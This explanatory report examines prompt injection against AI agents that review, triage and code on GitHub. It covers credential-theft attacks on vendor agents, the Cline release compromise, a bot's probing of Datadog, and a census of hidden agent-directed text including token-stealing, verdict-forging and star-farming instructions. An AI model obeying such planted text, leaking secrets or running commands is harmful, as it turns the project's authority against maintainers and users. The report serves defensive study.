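# Trust in open-source contributions when AI agents act on pull requests and documentation

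## How open-source projects take contributions and where AI agents come in

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy, change and share. Most open-source projects keep their code on a hosting platform, the largest being GitHub, where they receive corrections and additions from strangers. For most of open source's history, trust in these contributions depended on someone inside the project reading each change and accepting or rejecting it. Many projects now also have AI agents read these contributions. An agent is a language model with tools that reads a project's content and acts on it, for example by posting a comment or running a command. A stranger's text can therefore have effects before anyone in the project has read it, so projects need a way to tell their own instructions from outsiders' text.

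### From proposal to merge

A project keeps its files in a repository, which stores every past version along with the current one. A repository usually holds several parallel lines of work, called branches. The default branch is the project's accepted version, and it changes only when a maintainer, a person with the right to accept changes, merges something into it. An outside contributor is anyone who submits text or code without write access, the permission to change the repository directly.

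An outside contributor who finds a fault can open an issue, a public thread with a title, a description and comments. It takes more work to send a fix as a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. The contributor first makes a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account. They don't need the project's permission to change their fork, so they can work on it without the maintainers knowing. When the change is ready, the contributor opens a pull request from the fork. GitHub shows it as a page with the description and discussion, the commits (the saved steps of the work), the results of automated checks, and the diff, a line-by-line display of what would change. Maintainers review the pull request, can ask for changes, and then merge or close it.

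When it can, GitHub also creates a simulated merge, a temporary version of the project that includes the proposed change. Tools can build and test this version without changing the default branch. A tool that works from it reads the contributor's edits as ordinary project files, even though no maintainer has accepted them.

### Who may write where

GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, from least to most access: read, triage, write, maintain and admin. The read role lets a person fork the repository and open issues, and any account has roughly these rights on a public repository without asking. Triage adds the management of issues and pull requests. Write adds merging and pushing, which means uploading commits directly to the repository. Forgejo, free software for self-hosting code repositories, also requires write access to merge, according to its *Repository Permissions*.

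Strangers can write in only some parts of a project. Anyone with an account can write issues, comments and pull requests, including a pull request's title, description and proposed files. Strangers can only propose changes to the default branch, which contains the README (the front page of a repository), the documentation files and the definitions of automated jobs. Access to a wiki, a set of documentation pages that sits beside the code, depends on the project's settings. According to GitHub's *Changing access permissions for wikis*, only collaborators can edit a public repository's wiki by default, but a project can let anyone with an account edit it. Edits to an open wiki go live at once, without a pull request, so a stranger can change that documentation without a maintainer's consent.

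Projects are open to outside contributions by default, and GitHub made this easier to change in 2026. In February, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) introduced one setting that turns pull requests off and another that limits them to collaborators. In June, GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) added the same collaborator limit for issues. In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) let organisations set one cap, across all their repositories, on how many pull requests a person without write access may have open at a time.

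These settings respond to the growing volume of contributions. Ashley Wolf, who directs GitHub's open-source programmes, traced that growth in February 2026 in GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. In the days of mailing lists, a newcomer had to subscribe, learn the project's customs and format a patch correctly. The effort kept out people who were not serious, but also some serious contributors. The pull request removed much of that effort, and generative AI has removed most of the rest. Somebody can now produce a pull request in seconds, but reviewing one takes no less work than before. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty after a surge of AI-generated security reports, each of which took hours to check. The remedies Wolf mentions include automated triage, in which software reads incoming contributions.

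GitHub also labels issues, comments and pull requests with an author association, which describes the account's relation to the repository. The values include owner, member (of the organisation that owns the repository), collaborator (someone invited to the repository), contributor (someone who has committed to it before), first-time contributor, and none. The contributor label does not imply write access, and a person can have it because a maintainer merged their one typo fix three years ago.

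### Why reading used to be harmless

Open-source projects have traditionally let anyone propose a change but only a few people accept one, and permissions enforce both rules. Maintainers could also read a proposal safely, not because of any permission but because they were human. A maintainer might waste an afternoon on a bad pull request or be fooled into merging it, but until the merge, nothing in it could harm the project's files, passwords or users.

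Automated jobs strained this a little even before agents. A workflow is an automated job that runs when an event occurs, such as a new issue or pull request. The project defines it in a file in the repository, and GitHub runs it on a temporary machine, the runner, typically to build and test the software. Testing a pull request means executing a stranger's code, so the platform has to limit what that code can reach. It does this largely through the access token, a key that the workflow uses to read from or write to the repository. GitHub creates a new token for each job that expires when the job ends. Since a change that GitHub (2021) announced, a project can set the token to read, write or none for each kind of content, but pull requests from public forks get a read-only token regardless of these settings.

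Workflows triggered by the pull_request_target event are an exception, because they receive a token that can write even when the pull request comes from a public fork, according to GitHub's *Automatic token authentication*. Events can also fire by accident. Until GitHub's *Fix to improve security around creation of pull requests in public repos* (2023), a user with no rights over either branch could under rare conditions open a pull request, often by mistake, and start jobs the project had not expected. Still, a conventional workflow runs the commands in its file, and the prose in a pull request doesn't affect what the job does unless the workflow's author has carelessly pasted a title or description into one of those commands.

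### Four jobs for agents

AI agents take the prose in pull requests and documentation as input. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) sorts the agents working on GitHub into four classes by role, because agents in different roles differ in what they read and what they can do.

An issue triage agent reads the title and text of each new issue, adds labels, spots duplicates and ranks urgency. A workflow usually starts the agent when someone files an issue. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automating repository upkeep, recommends a triage agent named Repo Assist, which runs on every new issue or pull request, labels it, comments, and routes the work onward. GitHub warns in the guide that anyone can open an issue and so start a run that the project pays for.

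A code review agent reads a pull request's title, description, and diff, and often the surrounding files. It posts comments, and in some projects it can also approve the pull request or request changes, as a human reviewer can.

A workflow agent runs inside a workflow and can execute shell commands on the runner. A project might use one to repair failing tests. The agent reads what it needs for its task, such as test logs and source files, and can access anything in the workflow's environment, which often includes tokens and secrets such as the password for publishing a release. Nakibly and Babo call it a CI agent, after continuous integration, the practice of building and testing every change automatically.

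Coding agents write changes to a project's files. Some run in the cloud and work on issues that a maintainer assigns to them, while others run in a developer's editor. They read issues, pull requests and repository files, and often open pull requests of their own. In an ordinary case from Li et al. (2026), GitHub's Copilot opened a pull request, a human reviewer commented on it, and the agent responded with another commit. The agent treated the comment as an instruction, as it should, because acting on review comments is part of its job. But on most public projects, anyone with an account can comment on a pull request.

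The classes overlap in practice. A review agent often runs inside a workflow, where it also has a shell and a token, so a maintainer who knows the agent's purpose from its role still needs to check its configuration to see what it can do.

Such agents are now common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September code search that found roughly 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. Each of these ready-made components puts the vendor's agent into a workflow. The counts don't show how often each workflow runs or whether strangers can start it. Nakibly and Babo found that the supply of text is also growing, from 18.9 million new public issues and pull requests in June 2026 to 29.4 million in September.

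Agents also write a good deal of this material. *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (Tom's Hardware) reports GitHub figures showing that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. The Japanese trade article *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (@IT) gives a September total of 110 million. That total covers all of GitHub, including private repositories, so it isn't directly comparable with the public count above.

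### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text, and continues it. The agent software builds that sequence from the vendor's standing instructions, the prompt in the project's workflow file, the project's instruction file, then the title, description and diff of the pull request, and later the output of each command the agent runs. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md, contains the project's guidance for agents. It might explain how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. By May 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* described maintainers as converging on agents.md as a standard.

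Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written program passes a customer's name to a database separately from the command, so the database stores it as a name whatever it contains. A model receives instructions and data in the same sequence. It helps to label a pull request as untrusted and to train the model to give some parts of the sequence more weight than others. But the labels are also text in that sequence, and no surrounding program enforces the learned weighting. Nakibly and Babo conclude that the model has no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data.

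Prompt injection takes advantage of this. Someone places text in material an agent reads, worded so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. Researchers often call this form indirect, to distinguish it from a user typing the manipulative text straight into the model. The text can look ordinary. A note telling the triage agent to skip an issue is configuration when a maintainer writes it, but may well be an attack when a stranger does. A filter that looks only at the words will therefore get some cases wrong, however good it is. Deciding those cases requires knowing who wrote the text and whether anyone with authority accepted it, and the tokens the model receives don't include either fact unless the software adds it.

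Whose agent is exposed to a text depends on where the text sits. Maintainers write the README, and visitors' agents read it, for instance when somebody asks a coding assistant to add the library to their program. Strangers write issues and pull requests, and the maintainers' agents read them. When a pull request edits documentation, the maintainers' review agent reads the change first, and after a merge visitors' agents read it as the project's own words.

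### A date-parsing library

An invented project shows how these parts work together. Two maintainers, Ruth and Tomasz, spend their evenings looking after a small library that turns strings such as "3 March 2026" into dates a program can calculate with. Thousands of other programs depend on it. The repository holds the parser, a folder of tests, a documentation page on the accepted date formats, and an AGENTS.md file with instructions to run the tests before judging a change and to read 03/04/2026 as 3 April unless the caller asks for the American order.

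A stranger forks the repository and opens a pull request. The account is a few years old and has commits in other projects but none in this one, so GitHub labels its owner a first-time contributor. The pull request edits two files. It changes how the parser reads two-digit years, so that "3 March 49" means 2049 instead of 1949. It also updates the documentation page to describe the new rule and adds a paragraph of advice there on how other programs should call the library.

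Opening the pull request starts a workflow that runs a review agent. The agent receives the prompt that Ruth and Tomasz wrote, the instruction file, the stranger's title and description, and the diff of both files. It can run commands on the runner. The usual token for a fork's pull request is read-only, so the maintainers set the workflow to start on the event that grants a token with write access, which lets the agent post its review. A few minutes later the agent posts its comments and a recommendation on whether to merge. Ruth reads them on her phone the next morning. She normally looks through the diff as well, but less closely when the agent has found nothing wrong.

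## Why a pull request can now cause harm before it is merged

A stranger's pull request used to take effect when a maintainer merged it. An AI agent that starts on submission can read and act on the pull request before then, using the project's permissions. If the text can steer the agent, the stranger gets the use of those permissions without any maintainer having granted them.

These steps don't hold for every project. Conventional builds ran strangers' code before a merge long before agents existed, so harm before a merge was already possible. A project can require a maintainer to approve each run of the agent. Isbarov and colleagues point out that withholding approval stops the attack but leaves the contribution without automated review, while granting approval brings the exposure back. How much the agent can do depends on the event that starts it. Models also often ignore planted instructions,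 so the attack may fail.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave security engineers a name for a program that uses its own permissions to do something its user isn't allowed to do. It tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

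Every part had worked as designed. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the user's rights, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Checking for forbidden file names would have blocked legitimate requests and missed other sensitive files. Letting programs switch between two authorities worked until some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user who can't write to the billing file would have no such reference to give the compiler.

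A review agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It should use the project's authority to post a review, but only the stranger's authority, which is close to none, when it acts on a sentence in a stranger's description. The token in its environment gives it the same access in both cases. The problem is also harder to fix for the agent. Tymshare's compiler received the user's file name as a separate input, so a programmer could in principle have tied the user's rights to it, but a model has no such separate input.

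In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term prompt injection, describes three conditions that together make an agent easy to trick into leaking data. The agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. On a public repository, the private data are the keys and tokens on the runner, and the untrusted content is any issue or pull request. The agent can leak data through an ordinary comment, since anyone can read it. An agent that answers strangers in public threads therefore already meets the last two conditions, but the project can still decide whether to give it access to secrets.

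Willison is suspicious of products that promise to filter out such attacks, because catching 95% of them is not good enough in web security. But his conditions only concern theft. An agent with no access to secrets can still do damage on a stranger's behalf if it is allowed to label issues or approve pull requests.

### Two triggers for one pull request

GitHub has two main events that start a workflow when somebody opens a pull request, and they look almost the same in a workflow file. The first, pull_request, runs the workflow file from the proposed merge. This lets a stranger rewrite the job, so GitHub gives runs from forks a read-only token. It also withholds the project's other secrets from those runs, according to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*. The second, pull_request_target, runs the workflow file from the default branch, which the stranger can't edit, so GitHub lets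 that run use the secrets and have write access.

GitHub (2020) added the second event because a read-only token made it very difficult for projects to label outsiders' pull requests or comment on them. GitHub considered the new event safe because it runs only code that the project has accepted. But a workflow's author can make the workflow fetch the contributor's files and run them, for example to test them against a private package store. The contributor's code then runs with the project's secrets. This mistake is known as a "pwn request" (from slang for taking control of a computer).

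An AI reviewer usually needs permission to post comments and a key to the model vendor's service, which the project stores as a secret. So maintainers who want automated review of outsiders' work have a strong reason to choose pull_request_target, as Ruth and Tomasz did. When testing Google's workflow, Isbarov and colleagues also switched to pull_request_target so that secrets would be available to pull requests from forks.

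When a workflow gives an AI agent a pull request's title and diff, the title can change which commands the agent runs next, even if the workflow executes nothing from the fork. GitHub advises maintainers to make sure that a privileged workflow only inspects the contributor's code as data and never executes it. This is sound advice for a conventional build, but it does not remove the risk when an agent reads the text.

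In June 2026, GitHub released a version of its checkout tool that refuses common forms of the pwn request (GitHub, 2026). The tool copies repository files onto the runner. GitHub then announced that from 2 December it would block the privileged `pull_request_target` event in public repositories unless a project explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). It had first planned the change for 2 November, and it scheduled two trial windows of two hours each before the December date.

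A project that relies on the event to review outsiders' contributions can allow it again, and the default block doesn't apply to workflows triggered by issues or comments. Two security developers at the Python Software Foundation, quoted in Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026), warn that the event for new comments carries the same risk. Anyone can comment, and the workflow runs with the repository's token and secrets.

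### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks that went through all four steps on agents from three vendors. The title, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026), plays on "command and control", the channel an attacker uses to direct compromised machines. These attacks used GitHub as the channel. An outsider put text in a pull request or an issue, and the project's credentials came out in a comment or a commit. Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The results are for these products as they stood before publication, and Guan reports them by product rather than by model version.

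Anthropic's tool pasted a pull request's title into the agent's prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools, and let it inherit every environment variable, where a job often keeps its keys. Given a hostile title, the agent ran commands and published the model key and the GitHub token as a security finding. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and blocked the command that Guan had used, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan replied that the same information remained available by other means. GitHub withholds secrets from forks by default, so an outsider can steal them this way only if a project has chosen to expose them.

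Google's agent worked on GitHub issues, and its prompt included their titles, text and comments. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes an attack that used a fake section of instructions, after which Gemini publicly posted its own API key. The agent relied on the layout of the prompt, which did not prove who had written each part.

GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection, including the requirement that a person assign it an issue before it starts work. Guan wrote an issue with a harmless visible request and put further instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub hides on the page but the agent still receives. Whoever assigned the issue had therefore approved text they never saw. GitHub had also filtered secrets out of the agent's shell, scanned its commits for credentials and limited its network access. These measures failed because the filter protected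 only one of several processes on the machine, the scanner detected tokens only in their usual form, and the firewall had to let the agent reach GitHub to deliver its work. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it, paid Guan $500 and called the weakness an architectural limitation.

All three vendors paid bounties, but Lyons (2026) reported in The Register article *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the identifier public catalogues use for a known vulnerability. Guan told Lyons that some users were still on a vulnerable version. Maintainers who pin their workflows to one version of a tool, usually a sensible precaution, would have had no notice to update.

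### The unauthorised Cline release

Guan reported the flaws to the vendors, but an unknown party went further against Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, they published a new version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers install packages. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the only changes were the version number and an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. The package stayed up for about eight hours and did little harm, but the same access could have been used to publish malicious code.

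The weakness dated from 21 December 2025, when Cline added a workflow that used Anthropic's Claude Code Action to triage new issues. Cline let any GitHub user start the agent and let the agent run shell commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that the workflow put each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. In a copy of the repository, with the agent running Claude Opus 4.5, instructions planted in the title worked in all of his tests.

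Cline had limited the workflow's token to reading the repository and writing to issues, so it couldn't be used to push code. But the triage agent could still affect releases. GitHub keeps a cache of files between runs to save time, and the workflow shared its cache with the nightly release workflow, which had access to the publishing keys. Anyone who controlled the agent's runner could plant files in the cache and wait for the release job to load them.

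Khan reported this privately on 1 January and got no substantive response. When he went public on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its keys. But it deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked eight days later.

Nobody has proved that this token leaked through the triage agent. Khan saw signs of a tampered cache in the nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, and on 10 February received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold valid Cline credentials. He calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but says the first step is unclear. In his post-mortem, Rizwan presents the workflow as the cause. More important for maintainers, both accounts agree that the attack Khan described starts with an issue, which never goes through a merge. Rizwan's audit traced every commit on the default branch to team members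 or to reviewed pull requests, so the bad release reached users even though the project's merge rules were followed.

### An attacker that claimed to be an AI agent

Ten days after the Cline release, an account called hackerbot-claw began probing open-source workflows. Its profile described it as an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, which is hard to check from outside. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026 it opened 16 pull requests and two issues across nine repositories, including two owned by the monitoring company Datadog. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe what happened in the Datadog repositories in *When an AI agent came knocking*.

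Datadog also used AI to defend itself. Its model-based reviewer, BewAIre, checks the nearly 10,000 pull requests the company receives each week. The reviewer flagged the attacker's first pull request 33 seconds after it opened, but a workflow had already tried to run the attacker's command at 17 seconds. That command failed, but the attacker returned 18 minutes later with a second pull request that worked.

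The successful attack exploited a Datadog workflow that did not involve an AI agent. The workflow inserted the names of changed documentation files into a shell script, and the attacker had hidden a command in a file name. This gave the attacker enough access to push a new branch with a harmless commit. Datadog's rules stopped the attacker from changing the default branch or the release tags, and the workflow exposed no critical secrets.

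Later that morning, the account tried prompt injection by opening two issues in Datadog's main agent repository, aimed at a triage workflow built on Claude Code Action. One told the agent to label every open issue, and the other told it to edit the file that lists who is responsible for which code. The text showed some knowledge of the defensive instructions in Datadog's prompt. Claude recognised both attempts and carried on with the triage. Hamsen and colleagues were not much reassured. They cite a 21.7% chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model, and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5.

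### What is old and what is new

A sceptic could cite the Datadog case, where the old attack worked and the new one failed. Malicious pull requests threatened automated builds for years before anyone added AI agents to them. Astral, a maker of Python tools, traces the compromises of Ultralytics, tj-actions and Nx to familiar weaknesses such as pwn requests. Khan and Rizwan both say that the individual techniques in the Cline attack were old. A May 2026 survey, *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, counted 7,025 repositories of Python packages whose workflows use dangerous triggers. This is an upper bound, because the survey covered the workflow files but not the settings that might make them safe.

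Both also think the combination is new, and they have a point. An outsider can exploit a conventional build only if a workflow runs their code or pastes their text into a command, and programmers know how to remove such flaws. The standard fix for Datadog's file-name bug is to pass the names to the script as a variable, so that the shell treats them as text whatever they contain. There is no equivalent fix for a prompt. Hamsen and colleagues recommend keeping outsiders' text in a separate file for the model to read, choosing a recent model and restricting the tools it can use. Those steps make a successful attack less likely and limit the damage, but the model still has to read the text.

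Agents also give projects a reason to let strangers trigger automated work that they couldn't trigger before. Until December 2025, a stranger's issue at Cline waited for a person to read it, but afterwards it could start an agent with shell access. Rizwan writes that giving a model shell access while it processes untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user shell access. That overstates how reliably models obey instructions in that input, but it is a reasonable assumption for planning.

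The old weaknesses have also become easier to exploit. *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も* (三木, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Wiz named prt-scan. Starting on 11 March 2026, an attacker used six accounts and AI-driven automation to send more than 500 malicious pull requests that tried to exploit the pull_request_target weakness, over 475 of them within 26 hours. Most of the targets had taken precautions and were not harmed. Wiz put the success rate below 10%, which at that volume could still mean dozens of compromised projects.

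## What text written for AI agents on GitHub is used for

The attacks on Cline and Datadog became public because someone noticed them and wrote them up. Such cases don't show how often strangers plant text for agents, or who else writes it and why. Nakibly and Babo made the first large count in November 2026. They searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and the READMEs of two million repositories, for text that GitHub doesn't show to people but that agents receive in full. In the issues, pull requests and comments, they found 2,281 items with hidden text aimed at AI. Only 43 of these were attacks, and projects used 1,519 to coordinate their own agents.

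### How the count works

Most of the items come from a crawl of all public issues and pull requests opened between 1 June and 30 September 2026, about 95 million. The crawl is complete, so Nakibly and Babo base all their trends on it, but it holds only titles and descriptions. For comments, and for the months back to August 2025, they used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, which added roughly 47.6 million items. The archive has become incomplete, with about 2% of the crawl's issue volume in August 2026, so they treat its counts as lower bounds.

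People write issues, pull requests and READMEs in Markdown, a plain-text notation that GitHub turns into a formatted page. The detector extracted HTML comments, which the page doesn't show, from every item. In READMEs it also looked for invisible Unicode characters, formulas coloured to match the background, and text hidden by styling rules. Of the 107 READMEs with a confirmed finding, 105 used HTML comments, so the extra searches added little.

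Nakibly and Babo also tried a simpler method, searching a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, and 116 were false alarms. Some of these were ordinary English, and many were security reports quoting an attack or tests of filters meant to catch one. Programmers discuss prompt injection a great deal, so a keyword search of GitHub mostly finds those discussions rather than attacks.

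After a filter removed the routine markers of known bots, about 4.9 million items, 3.4% of the total, still had hidden text, most of it notes to human editors. A small, fast model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, read each item's title and hidden text, with instructions to flag anything doubtful, and flagged 34,448. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed those with more context, including the repository's name, and kept 13,141. A comparison with the projects' own templates then removed 7,890. Reviewers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand, reading each whole item on GitHub and, where it mattered, the project's code.

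That last step changed the results considerably. Of the 1,019 items that Terra labelled as attacks and that passed the template check, the reviewers confirmed 32. Another 830 were not findings, and 101 were projects' own markers, whose commanding tone resembles an attack. The reviewers also confirmed 11 attacks that had a milder label, for a total of 43. A second reviewer then labelled 243 items without seeing the first labels, and the two settled their disagreements by discussion. Nakibly and Babo don't report how often the two disagreed, which would be useful to know for such a small category.

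### The project's words under a stranger's name

The template check removed 60% of what the two models had confirmed. Many projects have a template for issues or pull requests, a form with headings to fill in. Template writers often put guidance in HTML comments to hide it from the finished page. GitHub copies the whole template, including these comments, into each new submission.

Suppose the maintainers of a date library add a hidden line to their pull request template, asking any agent to name the model it runs on. If two hundred people then send pull requests using the template, a detector would flag two hundred accounts that each appear to be hiding an instruction to an AI. But a maintainer wrote the line, and the contributors may never have noticed it.

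To identify hidden text that came from project templates, Nakibly and Babo fetched every version of each project's templates since August 2025 and compared them with the hidden text. They counted a match if the two were the same apart from case, punctuation and spacing, if one contained the other and was no more than twice as long, or if they shared at least 85% of their combined vocabulary. They did not discard text just because it appeared many times, since an attacker can also post the same text repeatedly. The check missed some template text. Reviewers traced 50 items from outside contributors back to a project's template, 32 of them from projects where the check had found no matching file.

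The models correctly identified the text as an instruction to an AI. Their mistake was mostly due to missing information about who wrote it. They saw only the hidden text and a rough description of the account that posted it, and the account did not show where the text came from. A better model with the same input would make the same error. The repository's history recorded the text's origin, but someone had to look it up.

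### Four uses

Nakibly and Babo sort the 2,281 findings into four categories, which turn up in different places:

| Use | Findings | In issues | In pull requests | In comments and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 511 | 287 | 721 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 89 | 260 | 25 |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 14 | 309 | 22 |
| Attacks | 43 | 39 | 4 | 0 |

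The largest category, first-party orchestration, consists of markers, which are short texts that a project's agents or tools use to signal to each other in a public thread. In 986 cases a model reads the marker as an instruction, and in the other 533 a script picks it up, for example to route an issue to a particular agent. The reviewers included a marker only if they found evidence of who wrote it and what reads it. They dropped 526 that only conventional automation read and 502 for which they found no reader. Owners, members, collaborators and project leads wrote 94% of the remaining markers.

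The second category is steering, which Nakibly and Babo call content override. About 40% of it configures a team's AI reviewer, including 43 findings that are just instructions to write in Japanese. About 11% are briefs that people write for an agent and hide from human reviewers. One in pandas-stubs, a Python project, contained a full plan for splitting a pull request into five. These briefs are well meant, but they leave human and AI reviewers seeing different text in the same pull request. Another 6% is promotion. Screenpipe asks every agent to put the project's header on files it creates, even in other people's projects.

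Defensive text, the third category, mostly sets rules for agents. In the crawl, 56% of it tells agents not to fill in sections meant for a person. OpenHands, for example, asks for a human to vouch for the testing. Roughly a third asks agents to identify themselves, and 4% consists of traps meant to expose them. Three projects, OpenHands, PostHog and Vexa, account for 69% of the defensive findings, so the practice is not yet widespread.

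READMEs have a different mix. Of the 107 with confirmed findings, 80 steer what visitors' agents write, 23 are defensive and four contain attacks. None contain orchestration, which makes sense because maintainers write READMEs for other people's agents.

Findings per million new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 in June 2026 to 9.2 in July, 14.7 in August and 15.4 in September. Orchestration accounts for almost all of the increase from June to September. It rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million, and the number of projects using it in the crawl rose from 11 to 69. Excluding orchestration, the rate was about 5.2 in June and 5.3 in September, with a temporary rise in August. There were 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks in the four months, too few to show a trend.

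### Defining an attack by its victim

The overall rate of about 16 per million is close to the rate measured on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, about 13 per million. It sorts them by objective, such as disrupting a model or protecting content from it. On GitHub, text with the same objective can be harmless or hostile, as with the instruction for a triage agent to skip an issue.

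Nakibly and Babo therefore classify hidden text by who would be harmed. They count it as an attack if its aim is to turn someone else's agent against the person or project it works for, for example by making it leak secrets, run commands, forge a verdict or mislead its user. Neither the author's standing nor intention decides whether the text is an attack, and an observer usually can't know the intention.

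The simplest case is an owner who plants hostile text in their own repository to test their own agent. The census leaves this out because the test is meant to involve no one else, but if the repository is public, a visitor's agent may read the text too. Nakibly and Babo acknowledge that the line between a self-test and an attack on visitors is uncertain.

Researchers' probes are harder to classify, and the rules for them depend on what the text could do. Reviewers excluded eleven probes because they could do no harm and showed that they were tests, for instance by sending data to an address that can't receive any. A probe that sends data to a working collection service counts as an attack, since the service can receive real secrets. Six of the 43 do this, and bounty hunters may well have written some of them. A text that asks for commands also counts as an attack even if it claims to be a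 test, which seems right because anyone can make that claim. The hackerbot-claw account, whose campaign reached Datadog, described itself as doing autonomous security work, according to blog.stephane-robert.info's *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot*.

Eleven of the 43 attacks, about a quarter, were a single account's scheme to collect stars. On 9 June 2026, the account filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories. The issue required any agent that took on the work to star all the account's repositories, follow the account and fork the repository before fixing anything. A rule based on ownership would allow this, since the owner wrote the issue in their own project. The harm is small, but it falls on the people whose agents pick up the task, because their accounts then recommend projects they have never looked at.

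Maintainers can also attack visitors. In one project's README, the lead developer had hidden an encoded instruction for visitors' agents to buy a cryptocurrency token, which is clearly an attack. The other README case, in a model-training project called LLaVA-OneVision, is more debatable. Its hidden text told coding agents to download everything, start a container and run the training without asking the user for confirmation. Someone who wanted to reproduce the training might welcome this, but the census counts it because the text removes a check that only the user should be able to waive.

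The clearest test of the definition is a case from outside the census. On 25 May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, released a version whose output told coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) explains that control codes hid the line from a person at a terminal but left it readable to any tool that captured the raw output. The maintainer considers generative AI unethical and, according to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), called the line "openly communicated resistance". The release notes strongly discouraged using that version with coding agents, but that warning doesn't amount to consent from the people running the agents, who could lose their tests. By the victim rule this is an attack, even though the maintainer had every right to change the library and was protesting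 rather than stealing.

Traps for agents are classed as defensive, though it isn't obvious that they all should be. Glama's *Open source has a bot problem* (2026) describes a maintainer of a popular list of agent tools who was receiving many machine-written pull requests. The maintainer added a note to the contribution guide offering automated agents a streamlined process if they added three robot emojis. Nakibly and Babo classify a nearly identical hidden line in another project as defensive. Yet the offer works by misleading the agent, and the agent's user may not want to be found out. The best argument for calling it defensive is that nobody has a legitimate interest in passing off an agent's work as their own when a project asks. That argument rests on a judgment about interests, which the definition can't avoid.

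### The 43 attacks

Nineteen attacks were attempts to steal the agent's secrets. In July 2026, for example, somebody opened what looked like an ordinary bug report about Google's Gemini CLI. Hidden text in the report claimed that the project's agent for finding duplicate issues was in a maintenance mode and instructed it to copy the workflow's access token to a place where a later step might expose it. The attack relied on the agent accepting a claim of authority because of its phrasing.

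Eight more were attempts to forge an agent's verdict. One issue in Microsoft's agent-framework repository contained a false note that it had already passed review and an instruction for the triage classifier to let it through. The agent was there to keep untrusted input out, so an attacker who controlled its answer could have let that input in.

The remaining 16 used the agent for a side job. Eleven of these were the star-collecting issues. A subtler one involved a small game bot on the chat service Discord. The bot files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent build them. In one request, a user also asked to be given a million points, with the award kept hidden during review. The request contained no technical exploit and relied only on the agent treating a player's wish as a specification. GitHub's author label would not help here, because it identifies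 the account that filed the issue, not the player who wrote the request.

Attacks are rare, about one in 3.3 million items, but that average is a poor guide to the risk for any particular project. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, including four against Gemini CLI. Excluding the eleven star-collecting issues, three quarters of the attacks (24 of 32) addressed a specific agent that the project runs, and 17 of those addressed a triage agent. Nine named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's workflow files first.

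Outsiders wrote nearly all the attacks on other people's projects. Thirteen attacks came from the repository owner's account, including the eleven star-collecting issues. Of the other 30, 29 came from accounts with no association with the project, and one came from an account that no longer exists. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted, and only two were less than a month old, so a rule against new accounts would have stopped very few attacks.

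When Nakibly and Babo fetched all 43 items again on 10 November 2026, 34 still had the hidden text intact, one had been edited and eight were gone. The star-collecting account had removed seven of the eight. Microsoft's Wassette was the only attacked project that had taken an attack down. Several others had closed the issue, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that looks through old issues for duplicates can still read it.

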